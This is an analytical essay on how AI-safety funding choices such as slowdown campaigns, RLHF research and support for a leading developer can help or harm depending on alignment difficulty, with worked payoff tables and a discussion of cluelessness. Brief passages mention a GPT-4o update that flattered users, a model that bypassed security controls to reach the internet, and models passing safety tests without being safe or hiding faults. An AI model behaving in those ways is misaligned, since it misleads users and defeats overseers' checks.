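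A campaign for a halt can succeed only if enough governments think alignment is hard, whether or not it is. A funder who backs one may achieve nothing if alignment is hard but governments think it is easy, and may help bring about a harmful halt if alignment is easy but governments think it is hard.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

In 2026, the people building AI systems publicly disputed whether to slow down or stay ahead. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that this could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown.

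That request is milder than a call for a halt. If alignment turned out to be easy, governments could leave the tools unused, and the payoff would be close to zero. But tools for slowing down make a slowdown more likely, whether or not it is a good idea. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, warned that the effort works only if it is international, and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

On 30 November, Amodei went further in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their newest models to train future ones, and to let the government halt development of a model too powerful to contain, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown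 in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued, and that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work.

Amodei still rejects a full stop, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". His position on a pause thus depends on how hard he thinks alignment is, which is an example of sign reversal.

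Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants AI companies to pause research and development as soon as possible and the United States to use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China too. So he and Amodei agree that losing to China would be bad, but disagree about whether a year or two of extra time would be enough.

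A country's lead in AI limits how much it can slow down alone. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan site, reports Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If that is right, a six-week delay by all the American companies would use up between a tenth and a quarter of the lead. The lead might just cover another six months of alignment work, but if alignment needed ten years, only an agreement with China could provide the time.

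Amodei also supports three bills to tighten restrictions on exports of advanced technology such as AI chips. So he is asking for both a slower pace at home and measures that preserve America's lead. These requests conflict less than the aims of the invented campaign and institute, since slowing China's progress would make it safer for American companies to slow down.

The opposition has several sources. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei does not say how to restrain the officials who would control a kill switch, and that rules only large companies can afford to follow would let those companies shut out competitors. This objection does not depend on alignment being easy, because a badly run regulator could do harm in either world. China called the proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's September article *Why are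 US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. An expert consulted for CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought an agreement to slow down might be even harder to reach than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September and said this put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI now wants common industry standards so that careful companies do not fall behind.

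A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued that society should limit how far AI can surpass people, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding even if it were perfectly aligned. If they are right, some slowdown near the point where people might lose control would help whether alignment is easy or hard. Nobody yet knows where that point is, and today's well-behaved models provide little evidence about it.

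### Training that makes models better behaved and easier to sell

A grant for technical research can also reverse sign. RLHF, which trains models on human ratings, makes them behave better and makes them better products. Both effects are welcome in the easy world. In the hard world, the better behaviour does not last as models become more capable, and the extra sales attract money and competitors that speed up the development of dangerous systems.

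After OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was trained with RLHF, in November 2022, people in AI safety argued about whether RLHF research had helped or harmed. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his work on the method at OpenAI. He argued that researchers need to put basic solutions into practice before they can make much progress on harder alignment problems, and that doing so shows which predicted failures happen. He thought that companies would have adopted something similar anyway, and that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate the models for longer, with a more sudden jump later.

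Critics also said that RLHF hides problems, because developers have less reason to search for deeper faults in a model that has learned to look good. Christiano replied that researchers could still study models trained without it. He conceded that if training on human judgements could never lead to a solution, that would be a powerful argument against RLHF, since most of its benefits would not be real. But he did not think this was the case. His view of whether RLHF helps or harms therefore depended on how hard he thought alignment was, and his critics were generally more pessimistic.

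They also disagreed about how much RLHF had sped up AI development. In the comments under the post, one critic estimated that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano found this implausible until the critic explained that their estimate of total AI investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion. He then agreed that an increase of 2–5% was reasonable, and guessed that it would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) by one or two weeks. He estimated the effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks in all. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because ChatGPT might have started a much more intense race and the money it attracted would go more directly into general AI.

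The critic worried more about new competitors than about the weeks of acceleration. To the critic, Google and Microsoft seemed less careful than the existing AI companies, and they might resist regulation. Another commenter suggested that large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and that the sudden arrival of powerful products might make the public want regulation. If so, RLHF's commercial success could have led to some caution as well as faster AI development.

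Christiano and the critic tried to separate the effect of RLHF from the effect of releasing any good chatbot by arguing about what OpenAI could have done instead. Christiano thought that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which the critic thought behaved too badly to be commercially viable. If Microsoft had trained Sydney with the next best method, RLHF had made a large difference. But a third commenter had only guessed that Microsoft trained it that way, and a single product is weak evidence.

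Despite the dispute, RLHF's effect in the easy world is fairly clearly positive, since it did make models easier to direct. Whether it helps or harms in the hard world is uncertain, because that depends on whether other companies would have developed the method at nearly the same time and whether it helps researchers find something better. Even the critic's estimate of 16 weeks is small compared with the 20-year moratorium that some campaigners want, so RLHF is a much weaker example of sign reversal than a halt.

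There was also disagreement about whether RLHF works well enough to count as progress. The blog Astral Codex Ten, discussing ChatGPT's early failures, objected that RLHF did not work very well, that it was sometimes bad when it did work, and that at some point AI systems could simply skip it. Only the last objection suggests that RLHF would fail in the hard world in particular. People can notice and correct poor results in a weak model, but they may not get the chance with a model that can choose whether its training affects it.

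A later event supports both sides. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it agree with nearly anything, including a user's claim to be both a god and a prophet. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. Lambert points out in the lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that the training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's own metrics. Optimists can note that users spotted the fault at once and OpenAI quickly fixed it, while pessimists can note that the metrics missed a fault obvious to users and ask what would happen if a model hid its fault.

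The improvements in Anthropic's models that Leike described in 2026 are a clearer success. They strengthen the case in the easy world, but they don't show what happens with models that people can no longer check.

The events of 2026 also suggest that safer training can speed up AI more directly than by attracting investors, the route debated in 2023. Developers now sometimes hold models back because they do not behave well enough. Anthropic delayed its next model partly to improve its alignment, and OpenAI paused work after a model bypassed security controls to reach the internet. If developers wait for better behaviour before going ahead, a better training method shortens the wait. In the easy world that is good, because the method has really fixed the problem that the delay was protecting people from. In the hard world, the method may make a model pass its tests without making it safe,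 and so remove one of the few things slowing development. The size of this effect depends on how often companies actually stop for safety reasons, and on whether their tests can distinguish a model that behaves well from one that only appears to.

### Research that matters only if alignment is hard

Theoretical research at (4, 0) seems a clear case of an intervention that is sometimes useless but never harmful. Even in the hard world it may do nothing, either because the problem is at levels 4–7, where such theory is of little use, or because dangerous systems arrive before the researchers finish.

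Alignment work can do harm in at least three ways. The first is by taking people away from other work. *Senses of Alignment By Default* sets out the argument that if advanced AI is aligned by default, alignment work may do net harm because it diverts resources from real problems and delays technical solutions to other risks. The forum LessWrong rejected the essay under its rule against AI-assisted writing, but the argument is clear enough to consider on its merits.

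A payoff accounts for the good that researchers would otherwise have done, but not for the good that the foundation could have done by spending its money elsewhere. If the grant hires people who would otherwise have done 1 point of good in either world, for example by working on defences against engineered viruses, its payoff falls from (4, 0) to (3, −1). The grant is then sign-reversing, although the loss cannot exceed the good that those people would have done. The loss from a halt isn't limited in this way, because a halt affects everyone who would have benefited from AI.

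The theory might also help people build more capable systems, because a better understanding of how neural networks learn could make them easier to train. This would bring benefits sooner in the easy world and danger sooner in the hard world, so a large enough effect would reverse the sign in the opposite direction, making the payoff positive in the easy world and negative in the hard one. Christiano expects safety research in general to contribute only a small part of total AI progress, because few people do it and they are not trying to speed things up. Theory that is far from any product probably contributes even less, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

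Finally, theoretical results can influence policy. A persuasive argument that alignment is nearly impossible would help the campaign for a halt, and a halt would do harm if the argument were wrong. A mathematical guarantee that covered only a simplified system could instead reassure developers in the hard world. Both effects require politicians or companies to act on technical work that may be difficult to understand. For most theoretical grants, this seems less likely than the work having no effect on policy, so (4, 0) remains a reasonable approximation unless the research would take scarce people from other safety work or has an obvious use in building more capable AI.

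## How opposite effects cancel inside one portfolio

A foundation unsure whether to slow AI development or help a careful developer get ahead may do both, reasoning that one of the two must be right. Suppose it is considering two grants. *Slow* pays for work towards an international agreement to develop the most capable systems more slowly, and scores (+6, −3) per $10 million. *Lead* pays for computing power and political support for one cautious developer, and scores (−6, +3). These figures are invented, like the earlier ones.

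Slow and Lead are a *mirror-image pair*, meaning two interventions whose payoffs are equal in size and opposite in sign in every world. The campaign for a halt and the institute are also a mirror-image pair, but any board would notice their conflict because the institute exists to oppose the campaign. The conflict between Slow and Lead is easier to miss, because the people running them may never have heard of each other and both groups can sincerely say that they work for safe AI.

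### What $20 million buys

If the foundation makes one grant of each kind, the total is 6 − 6 = 0 in the hard world and −3 + 3 = 0 in the easy world. The same $20 million, split equally between theoretical research (P) and safety training for small developers (Q), would do 4 points of good in the hard world and 2 in the easy one. Dividing the money differently between Slow and Lead doesn't help:

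| To Slow | To Lead | Hard world | Easy world |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | – | +12 | −6 |
| $15m | $5m | +6 | −3 |
| $10m | $10m | 0 | 0 |
| $5m | $15m | −6 | +3 |
| – | $20m | −12 | +6 |

No split between Slow and Lead does good in both worlds, because money for one cancels money for the other. Giving $15 million to Slow and $5 million to Lead has the same effect as giving $10 million to Slow alone, so the foundation spends $20 million to get the effect of $10 million.

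An even split between Slow and Lead eliminates both the variance and the expected return. At *h* = 0.4, each grant on its own has a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and the two together have a standard deviation of zero, as the formula predicts for a correlation of −1. Their expected values, +0.6 for Slow and −0.6 for Lead, also cancel. An equal split between P and Q has an expected value of 2.8 and a standard deviation of about 1. A foundation that cared only about minimizing variance would therefore prefer the split between Slow and Lead, even though it has no net effect.

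Investors can build the same portfolio from a single company's shares. Suppose somebody owns the share that costs $100 and will go to $130 or $80, and also sells a borrowed one. If the price rises, they gain $30 on the share they own and lose $30 on the one they sold. If it falls, they lose $20 on the first and gain $20 on the second. This isn't diversification, because both positions are bets on one company. Slow and Lead are likewise both bets on how hard alignment is, though this isn't clear from the grants' names.

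The investor is still better off than the foundation, because after closing both positions the investor gets the original money back, less a fee for borrowing the share. The foundation has spent its $20 million, and a few dozen capable people have spent several years undoing each other's work.

### When a mix can do good in both worlds

Most pairs are not exact mirror images. Suppose that grant A pays +*a* in the hard world and −*b* in the easy world, while grant B pays −*c* in the hard world and +*d* in the easy world, where all four letters stand for positive numbers. A foundation makes *x* grants to A and *y* grants to B. If the payoffs simply add up, the totals are

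hard world: *ax* − *cy*

easy world: *dy* − *bx*

The hard-world total is positive when *ax* > *cy*, which means that *x*/*y* must be larger than *c*/*a*. The easy-world total is positive when *dy* > *bx*, so *x*/*y* must be smaller than *d*/*b*. A mix that does good in both worlds must satisfy both conditions:

*c*/*a* < *x*/*y* < *d*/*b*

Such a ratio exists only if *c*/*a* is smaller than *d*/*b*. Multiplying both sides by *ab* turns this into *ad* > *bc*.

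The condition compares two ratios and doesn't depend on the size of the budget or the foundation's credence. Grant A adds *a*/*b* points in the hard world for every point it subtracts in the easy one, while Grant B subtracts *c*/*d* points in the hard world for every point it adds in the easy one. If *a*/*b* is greater than *c*/*d*, some mix of the two grants has a positive net effect in both worlds.

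Slow gains 2 hard-world points for each easy-world point it loses, and Lead loses 2 for each one it gains. Because these ratios match, *ad* and *bc* are equal, at 18, and no mix of the two grants can gain points in one world without losing points in the other. This can happen even if one grant is stronger. If Lead were twice as strong, at (−12, +6), *ad* and *bc* would both be 36, and two grants to Slow would exactly cancel one to Lead.

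When *ad* is smaller than *bc*, mixing does active harm. Let A pay (+2, −3) and B pay (−6, +1). A might be a push for an agreement so weak that it gains little time in the hard world and still delays useful products in the easy one. B might be an attempt to build a lead so publicly that rivals hurry to catch up. Here *ad* is 2 and *bc* is 18:

| To A | To B | Hard world | Easy world |
|---|---|---|---|
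| $20m | – | +4 | −6 |
| $15m | $5m | 0 | −4 |
| $10m | $10m | −4 | −2 |
| $5m | $15m | −8 | 0 |
| – | $20m | −12 | +2 |

One grant each to A and B loses a total of 4 points in the hard world and 2 in the easy one. Every split that gives A between a quarter and three quarters of the money does harm in both worlds, and a foundation trying to spread its bets would choose a split in that range. Giving everything to A or everything to B at least does good in one world.

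A small shared harm is enough to make a mirror-image pair lose in both worlds. Suppose that Slow and Lead both lobby the same politicians, and that their quarrel turns AI safety into a party-political issue, which lowers each grant's payoff by 1 point in either world. Slow then yields (+5, −4) and Lead yields (−7, +2), so funding one of each loses 2 points whether alignment is hard or easy. A side benefit common to both grants would instead make the pair gain in both worlds, and some pairs of sign-reversing grants already have a favourable ratio without one.

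Totals for only two worlds can also hide a bet. Suppose that the payoffs of Slow and Lead vary across the three bands of the ten-level difficulty scale:

| | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–7 | Levels 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | −3 | +4 | +8 |
| Lead | +3 | +2 | −14 |
| One of each | 0 | +6 | −6 |

A foundation that gives equal credence to the two upper bands still scores Slow at (+6, −3) and Lead at (−6, +3), so it would conclude that the pair has no effect, even though it has bet that alignment is moderately difficult. If it later moved credence from levels 8–10 to levels 4–7, the pair would look worth funding. The two grants therefore cancel exactly only if they have opposite effects at every level, and few real grants can be that closely matched.

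### When grants change each other's effects

If payoffs add up, an even split between A and B does exactly as well in each world as the average of funding only A and funding only B. In the unfavourable example, the split's payoff in the hard world is −4, halfway between +4 for funding only A and −12 for funding only B. A mix can then do harm in both worlds, but in each world it does no worse than the worse of the two single-intervention plans.

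Payoffs may not be additive, because a half-implemented policy may have much less than half its full effect. SammyDMartin, one of the writers who ranked the three governance strategies, made this point in a reply to a reader, calling a half-successful moratorium "the worst of all worlds" on the assumption that alignment is feasible. Developers who obey it lose the chance to build defences in time, and someone who ignores it may then create the misaligned system that those defences could have stopped.

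In the middle band, levels 4–7, both Slow and Lead do good. If the foundation gives Slow the whole $20 million, an agreement takes hold everywhere and researchers solve the problem in the time gained, for +8 points. If it gives everything to Lead, the careful developer gets a year ahead and spends the year on safety, for +4. Adding half of each payoff gives +6 for an even split. But half the money for Slow might produce an agreement that only careful countries respect, and the developer Lead supports might be in one of them. The agreement would then erase that developer's lead, and a careless rival would build the dangerous system first. If that outcome is worth −6, the even split is worse than funding either one alone, and worse than spending nothing.

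The harm from a partial agreement depends on how far behind the rivals are. If they are six months behind, slowing the leaders by two years delays the first dangerous system by six months at most, and the rivals lead for the remaining eighteen months. If they are five years behind, the same agreement delays that system by the full two years. A partial agreement might also help at levels 8–10, where the careful developer's system would have been as dangerous as anyone else's, so even a short delay is useful.

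Lead can also damage Slow. SammyDMartin and colleagues warn that a race for strategic advantage could destroy the international trust that a later moratorium would need. A moratorium might hold back the AI tools that inspectors could use to check compliance. The foundation would miss both effects if it scored each grant in isolation.

Other interventions work better together than separately. In the hard world, theoretical research may come too late to help, and a slowdown without any research leaves the problem unsolved. The separate effects of $10 million for Slow and $10 million for P add up to (+10, −3). If the extra time doubles what the research achieves in the hard world, the total becomes (+14, −3). In the hard world, that beats the +12 from putting all $20 million into Slow and the +8 from putting it all into P. The easy-world loss from delayed medicines remains, unless the research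 shows that existing methods suffice and so ends the slowdown early.

This advantage shrinks if the research also speeds up AI. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who has funded AI safety since about 2009, told the podcast host Steve Hsu that safety work is a "double-edged sword" because developers use nearly every safety advance to make their systems more capable. If he is right, the researchers use up some of the time that Slow gains for them.

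Even a lead and a slowdown can work together if the lead comes first. In an April 2026 interview on Hsu's podcast, Tallinn said that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI company DeepMind, once planned to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use the lead time to make the technology safer. The lead would have given DeepMind time to pause. According to Tallinn, the plan failed once OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI appeared, because talent and ideas moved between the companies and none of them got far ahead.

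### Why a foundation may not notice

Suppose that the foundation runs Slow and Lead as separate programmes. It hires somebody who expects alignment to be hard to run Slow, and somebody who expects it to be easy to run Lead, since each job needs a believer. At the end of the year one reports that Slow is worth 6 points if alignment is hard, and the other that Lead is worth 3 points if alignment is easy. Both are correct. The mistake comes when the board adds the two numbers, or simply notes that it has a good grant for each case. If it compared portfolios by adding up each grant's score in its best world, it would get this:

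| Portfolio, one grant of each | Sum of best-world scores | Real total if hard | Real total if easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and Lead | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| P and Q | 6 | +4 | +2 |
| The unfavourable pair | 3 | −4 | −2 |

This method overrates all three portfolios, because the hard world and the easy world cannot both be real. It overrates Slow and Lead the most and ranks them first. It overrates P and Q less because a grant that is merely useless in its bad world does not reduce the value of the grant paired with it.

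Measuring results does not correct the error. Slow's staff can count the governments that back an agreement, and Lead's staff can count how many months their developer is ahead of its rivals. Both numbers may rise in the same year, and each programme may deserve more money by its own standards. Whether a rise in either number is good or bad depends on how hard alignment actually is, which may remain unknown until it is too late to change the grants.

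To find the cancellation, somebody has to assume one world at a time and add up all the grants' payoffs in it, including the negative ones. This is hard if each programme's staff estimate payoffs only in the world their programme was set up for. The person running Slow has little reason to work out what harm a delay would do if alignment were easy, and may think the question irrelevant. The sum should also include a foundation's investments, because investing in an AI company affects the company as well as the foundation's income.

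### A funder on both sides

Tallinn has supported both AI companies and efforts to restrain them. He led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic and invested early in DeepMind, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?* counts nearly 180 startups among his investments, about half a dozen of them laboratories doing fundamental AI research. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In 2025 the institute launched a statement that nobody should rush to build superintelligence without broad support from scientists and the public.

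Tallinn told Semafor that he invested mainly "to displace money that doesn't care". An investor who worries about AI takes a place that would otherwise go to somebody who does not, and gets a voice in the company. He told Hsu that he also tries not to speed companies up, so he never becomes a major investor. Leading Anthropic's funding round fits poorly with that rule, even if his own share of the money was modest. At the time, he was glad to see a company focused on safety, but he called its creation "proliferation" because another competitor might speed up the race.

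Jaan Tallinn describes his general policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that well-known founders have no trouble raising money without him, that he can give more away when he is richer, and that the world needs his giving more if AI progresses faster. The last argument describes a hedge, because fast progress raises the value of his shares just when he most wants money for safety work. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* reports that he funded $51 million in grants that year across all his giving.

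Whether the two sides cancel depends largely on what other investors would have done. Suppose an investor puts $10 million into a developer, with the same effect as Lead, and gives another $10 million to Slow. If nobody else would have supplied the investment, the total is (0, 0). If others would have supplied nine tenths of it, the investment has only a tenth of Lead's effect and the total is (+5.4, −2.7). Profits also affect the total. If the shares triple in value and the investor gives the resulting $30 million to Slow as well, the total is (+18, −9) even if nobody else would have invested. The investor has then funded a good deal of slowing down, which risks doing harm if alignment is easy.

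Tallinn thinks Anthropic would have raised as much without him from ordinary venture capital, perhaps at a better price. He concedes that having investors known to care about safety may have helped the company recruit its first staff, which ordinary venture capital could not have done. He also accepts that his policy works badly if very powerful AI arrives soon, because he can't easily sell shares in private companies and the profits may come too late to spend.

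His investments have given him less influence than he hoped. In 2023, after Anthropic and other laboratories he had funded did not sign the pause letter, he told Semafor that "Plan A failed" and that governments should cap the computing power used to train new models. Three years later he praised Anthropic for holding back the release of a powerful model, Mythos, but said he had played no direct part in the decision. The board had grown, so each investor had less influence. He had also turned down a board seat because he saw a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute. His advocacy thus reduced his influence as an investor. Anyone who scored his investments and his campaigning separately and added the results would miss this loss.

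Tallinn said on Hsu's podcast in 2026 that "sign uncertainties are everywhere", and explained that a funder can be far more confident of having an effect than of the effect being good. He still does not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest in Anthropic.

A company can end up on both sides without being a funder. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported in June that Anthropic was urging a global pause on development. A commentary from the National University of Singapore notes that the *Financial Times* reported, on the day the proposal appeared, that Anthropic had placed engineers with the US National Security Agency to deploy Mythos for offensive cyber operations. The commentary doesn't consider this disqualifying, but it warns against building rules mainly around the preferences of leading AI companies,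 because they have the most to gain from continued development.

A global pause resembles Slow, and helping one country's security services use the strongest models is closer to Lead. Even if the two were exact opposites in theory, they would not cancel here, because the pause proposal has an effect only if governments act on it, while the engineers helping the security services were already at work, if the *Financial Times* report is right.

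## Expected value when the sign is uncertain

Slow and Lead cancel out when a foundation funds both, but it could still fund just one. Which one to fund, if either, depends on *h*, the foundation's credence that the world is hard.

### The threshold credence

Slow scores 6 points in the hard world and −3 in the easy one, so its expected value is 6*h* − 3(1 − *h*) = 9*h* − 3. Lead's expected value is the negative of this, 3 − 9*h*. Both are zero when *h* is one third. Only Slow has positive expected value above that point and only Lead does below it, so at most one of them is ever worth funding.

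Diminishing returns are the best reason for a large funder to spread money over unrelated causes, but they don't justify funding Lead at *h* = 0.4. Even if a third grant to Slow is less useful than the first, the first $10 million for Lead still loses 0.6 points on average. A foundation that has used up the good opportunities in Slow should spend the rest of its money on something other than Lead, or keep it.

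The same calculation works for any sign-reversing intervention. If it pays +*a* in the hard world and −*b* in the easy one, its expected value is *ah* − *b*(1 − *h*), which is zero at

*h* = *b*/(*a* + *b*)

This is the *threshold credence*, and the intervention is worth funding when credence in the hard world is above it. An intervention that has a value of −*c* in the hard world and +*d* in the easy one has a threshold of *d*/(*c* + *d*) and is worth funding below it.

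The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two payoffs. The campaign for a halt, at (+10, −5), has higher stakes than Slow but the same threshold, 5/15. An intervention that does nine times as much good in the hard world as harm in the easy one is worth funding at any *h* above 10%. If two interventions aren't mirror images, their thresholds differ. When *ad* is greater than *bc*, there is a range of credences at which both are worth funding, and when it is smaller, there is a range at which neither is.

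Overheads create a similar gap for a mirror-image pair. Suppose that every grant loses 0.5 points in either world because it takes up the time of people who would otherwise do something useful. Slow is then worth 9*h* − 3.5, which is positive only if *h* is above 39%, and Lead is worth 2.5 − 9*h*, which is positive only if *h* is below 28%. The foundation should fund neither if *h* is between roughly 28% and 39%, and funding both loses one point at any *h*.

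The gap widens further if the foundation has better uses for its money. Theoretical research (P) is worth 4*h*, so Slow beats it only when 9*h* − 3 is more than 4*h*, or when *h* is above 60%. Safety training for small developers (Q) is worth 2(1 − *h*), and Lead beats it only when *h* is below one seventh, or about 14%. Slow therefore does good on average when *h* is above 33%, but it is the best of the four grants only when *h* is above 60%.

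### What it is worth to know which world is real

The *value of information* is how much better a funder expects to do if it learns which world is real before choosing. A foundation with money for one grant and an *h* of one third expects 0 points if it must choose between Slow and Lead without learning more. If it could find out first, it would fund Slow in the hard world and Lead in the easy one, and would expect ⅓ × 6 + ⅔ × 3 = 4 points.

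With P and Q, the uninformed foundation expects 4/3 points from either grant, and the informed one expects ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 2 = 8/3. Ordinary uncertainty therefore halves the expected gain, while uncertainty about interventions that reverse sign reduces it to zero.

| *h* | Slow or Lead, uninformed | Slow or Lead, informed | P or Q, uninformed | P or Q, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
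| 33% | 0 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

Information is worth three times as much for Slow and Lead as for P and Q at every *h*, because a wrong choice loses three times as many points. In the hard world, a foundation that picks Lead gets −6 instead of +6, a loss of 12 points, while one that picks Q over P loses 4. In the easy world, the wrong choice loses 6 points for Slow and Lead and 2 for P and Q.

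Real research is not certain. Suppose a study finds either that the world is hard or that it is easy, and is right 80% of the time in either case. If a foundation starts with *h* at one third, a "hard" result raises *h* to two thirds, which makes Slow worth 3 points, and an "easy" result lowers it to one ninth, which makes Lead worth 2. The chance of a "hard" result is 40%, so the study is worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4 points for each grant it guides.

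The same study would not help a foundation that starts at 10%. Even a "hard" report would raise its credence only to 31%, and it would still fund Lead. A foundation that starts at 80% would still fund Slow after an "easy" report, which would lower its credence only to 50%. Studies of alignment difficulty are therefore most useful to funders near the threshold.

Whether to pay for such a study also depends on the size of the budget. If the study costs $10 million, a foundation with $20 million would have one grant left and expect 2.4 points, slightly less than the 2.7 it could get from two grants to P and Q. With $30 million, it would expect 4.8 points after the study, against 4 from three grants to P and Q. The study costs the same no matter how much money its result guides, and other funders can also use the result if the foundation publishes it.

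The available tests are probably less informative than this one, since a hard world may look easy until very powerful systems exist. If models always pass a test in the easy world and fail it only 20% of the time in the hard world, a failure would show that the world is hard, but a pass would lower *h* only from 33% to 29%. For a foundation whose *h* is one third, this test is worth 0.8 points per grant, a fifth of the value of certainty.

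*complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some of the most important questions about the far future are hard but not hopeless to investigate, and that effective altruists have wrongly put their effort into easier and less important ones. The writer expects that an hour, a week or a decade of thought about such a question would move their central estimate but reduce the remaining uncertainty only a little. For alignment difficulty, a modest shift in the central estimate could be worth a lot to a foundation whose estimate is 30% and nothing to one whose estimate is 80%.

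### Not knowing the sign

If the foundation thinks a slowdown is equally likely to help or harm, Slow is worth 1.5 points. It is worth nothing only if the foundation's credence that a slowdown would help is exactly one third. The foundation therefore shouldn't treat Slow as worth nothing just because nobody knows whether a slowdown would help or harm.

Complete ignorance doesn't determine a credence either. Dividing credence equally between the two worlds gives an *h* of 50%. Dividing it equally among the three bands of the ten-level difficulty scale gives 67%, because two of the bands are hard, and dividing it equally among the ten levels gives 70%. Slow is then worth 1.5, 3 or 3.3 points, depending only on how the possibilities are divided.

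All three calculations rely on the Principle of Indifference, which requires equal credence in possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Greaves illustrates its weakness with a book drawn from a shelf. The principle gives a probability of one half that the book is red if the only possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a much lower probability if they are all the possible colours. Greaves still thinks the principle works in some cases, and she distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about consequences.

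Hilary Greaves uses the term "simple cluelessness" for cases where the evidence about an act's unforeseeable effects is symmetric. Helping an old lady across the road shifts when strangers meet by a few seconds, and eventually changes which children are born. One of them might become a murderous dictator. But for any story in which helping her leads to the dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. Both deserve the same credence, so the possible dictator makes no difference to the expected value of helping.

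The actual good and bad effects of an act do not cancel out. If an act had 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to do 1 point of good or 1 point of harm, the total would on average be about 80 points from zero. With a million effects, it would be about 800. The expected total is still zero, because the person acting has no more reason to expect good than harm.

Complex cluelessness arises when somebody choosing between two acts has reasons to think that one will tend to have much better indirect consequences, has different reasons to think that the other will, and can't see how to weigh them up. Greaves's example is paying for bednets, which protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives affects population size, and there are serious arguments that this is good and serious arguments that it is bad. The two sets of arguments are not symmetrical, and she holds that no plausible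 principle requires equal credence in a claim and its denial just because the arguments are inconclusive.

The choice between Slow and Lead is one such case. Slowing down would give more time for research, while getting ahead could let a careful developer build defences. Neither argument is matched by an equally plausible argument for the opposite conclusion, so the evidence doesn't guarantee that the expected value is zero.

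The board can test whether it values Slow at zero. Suppose Slow also trained a few diplomats, a side benefit worth 0.1 points in either world. If Slow's expected value had been exactly zero, Slow would now be worth funding. If the board is still as undecided as before, it did not value Slow at zero. It either hadn't worked out its credence or didn't have a single one.

Greaves explores the idea that people in this position should have a set of credences. If the foundation's *h* covers everything from 0.2 to 0.6, the expected value of Slow runs from −1.2 to +2.4, and being unsure where it falls in that range is different from being sure that it is zero. She allows that the correct response may be simply to settle on one credence and act on it.

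In *Maximal Cluelessness*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen combines this sort of deep uncertainty with the *maximality rule*, which permits any option unless some alternative is better under every credence in the set. He concludes that no compelling theory of choice supports the usual priorities of effective altruists, takes the long-term future seriously and also adequately reflects how uncertain people are. Under the maximality rule, the foundation whose *h* runs from 0.2 to 0.6 could fund Slow, Lead or neither. But it could not fund both when grants have overheads, because the pair loses a point at every *h* and funding neither loses none.

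DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, goes further and argues that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on the basis of its total consequences for everyone. People are unaware of many possible outcomes and know others only vaguely, so any precise expected value depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. He attributes to MacAskill and Soares the reply that unknown effects cancel out in expectation, and answers that discovering a new consequence should change what a person believes about the undiscovered ones. For example, a foundation that had thought of five ways a slowdown could backfire and then discovered a sixth would have reason to suspect that there were more.

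This answer works against exact cancellation, but it doesn't show that the foundation can't make a best guess. Ngo objects that people are also unaware of possible consequences in everyday decisions and yet make them sensibly. DiGiovanni replies that everyday decisions don't depend on arbitrary modelling choices, whereas decisions about the far future do. It is debatable whether alignment difficulty is more like the everyday case. Nobody has seen a superintelligent system, but researchers can run experiments that bear on how one might behave.

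DiGiovanni's conclusion also applies to every other grant, including P and Q, since their effects on the far future are unknown too, so it gives a foundation no reason to avoid sign-reversing interventions in particular. He points out that values such as honesty and compassion could still guide someone who accepted the conclusion.

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of his argument and received 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the judges saw promise in the winning essays, but that their minds "have not been significantly changed". This is weak evidence that the argument is sound, because the judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, two of whom had written in defence of some form of cluelessness.

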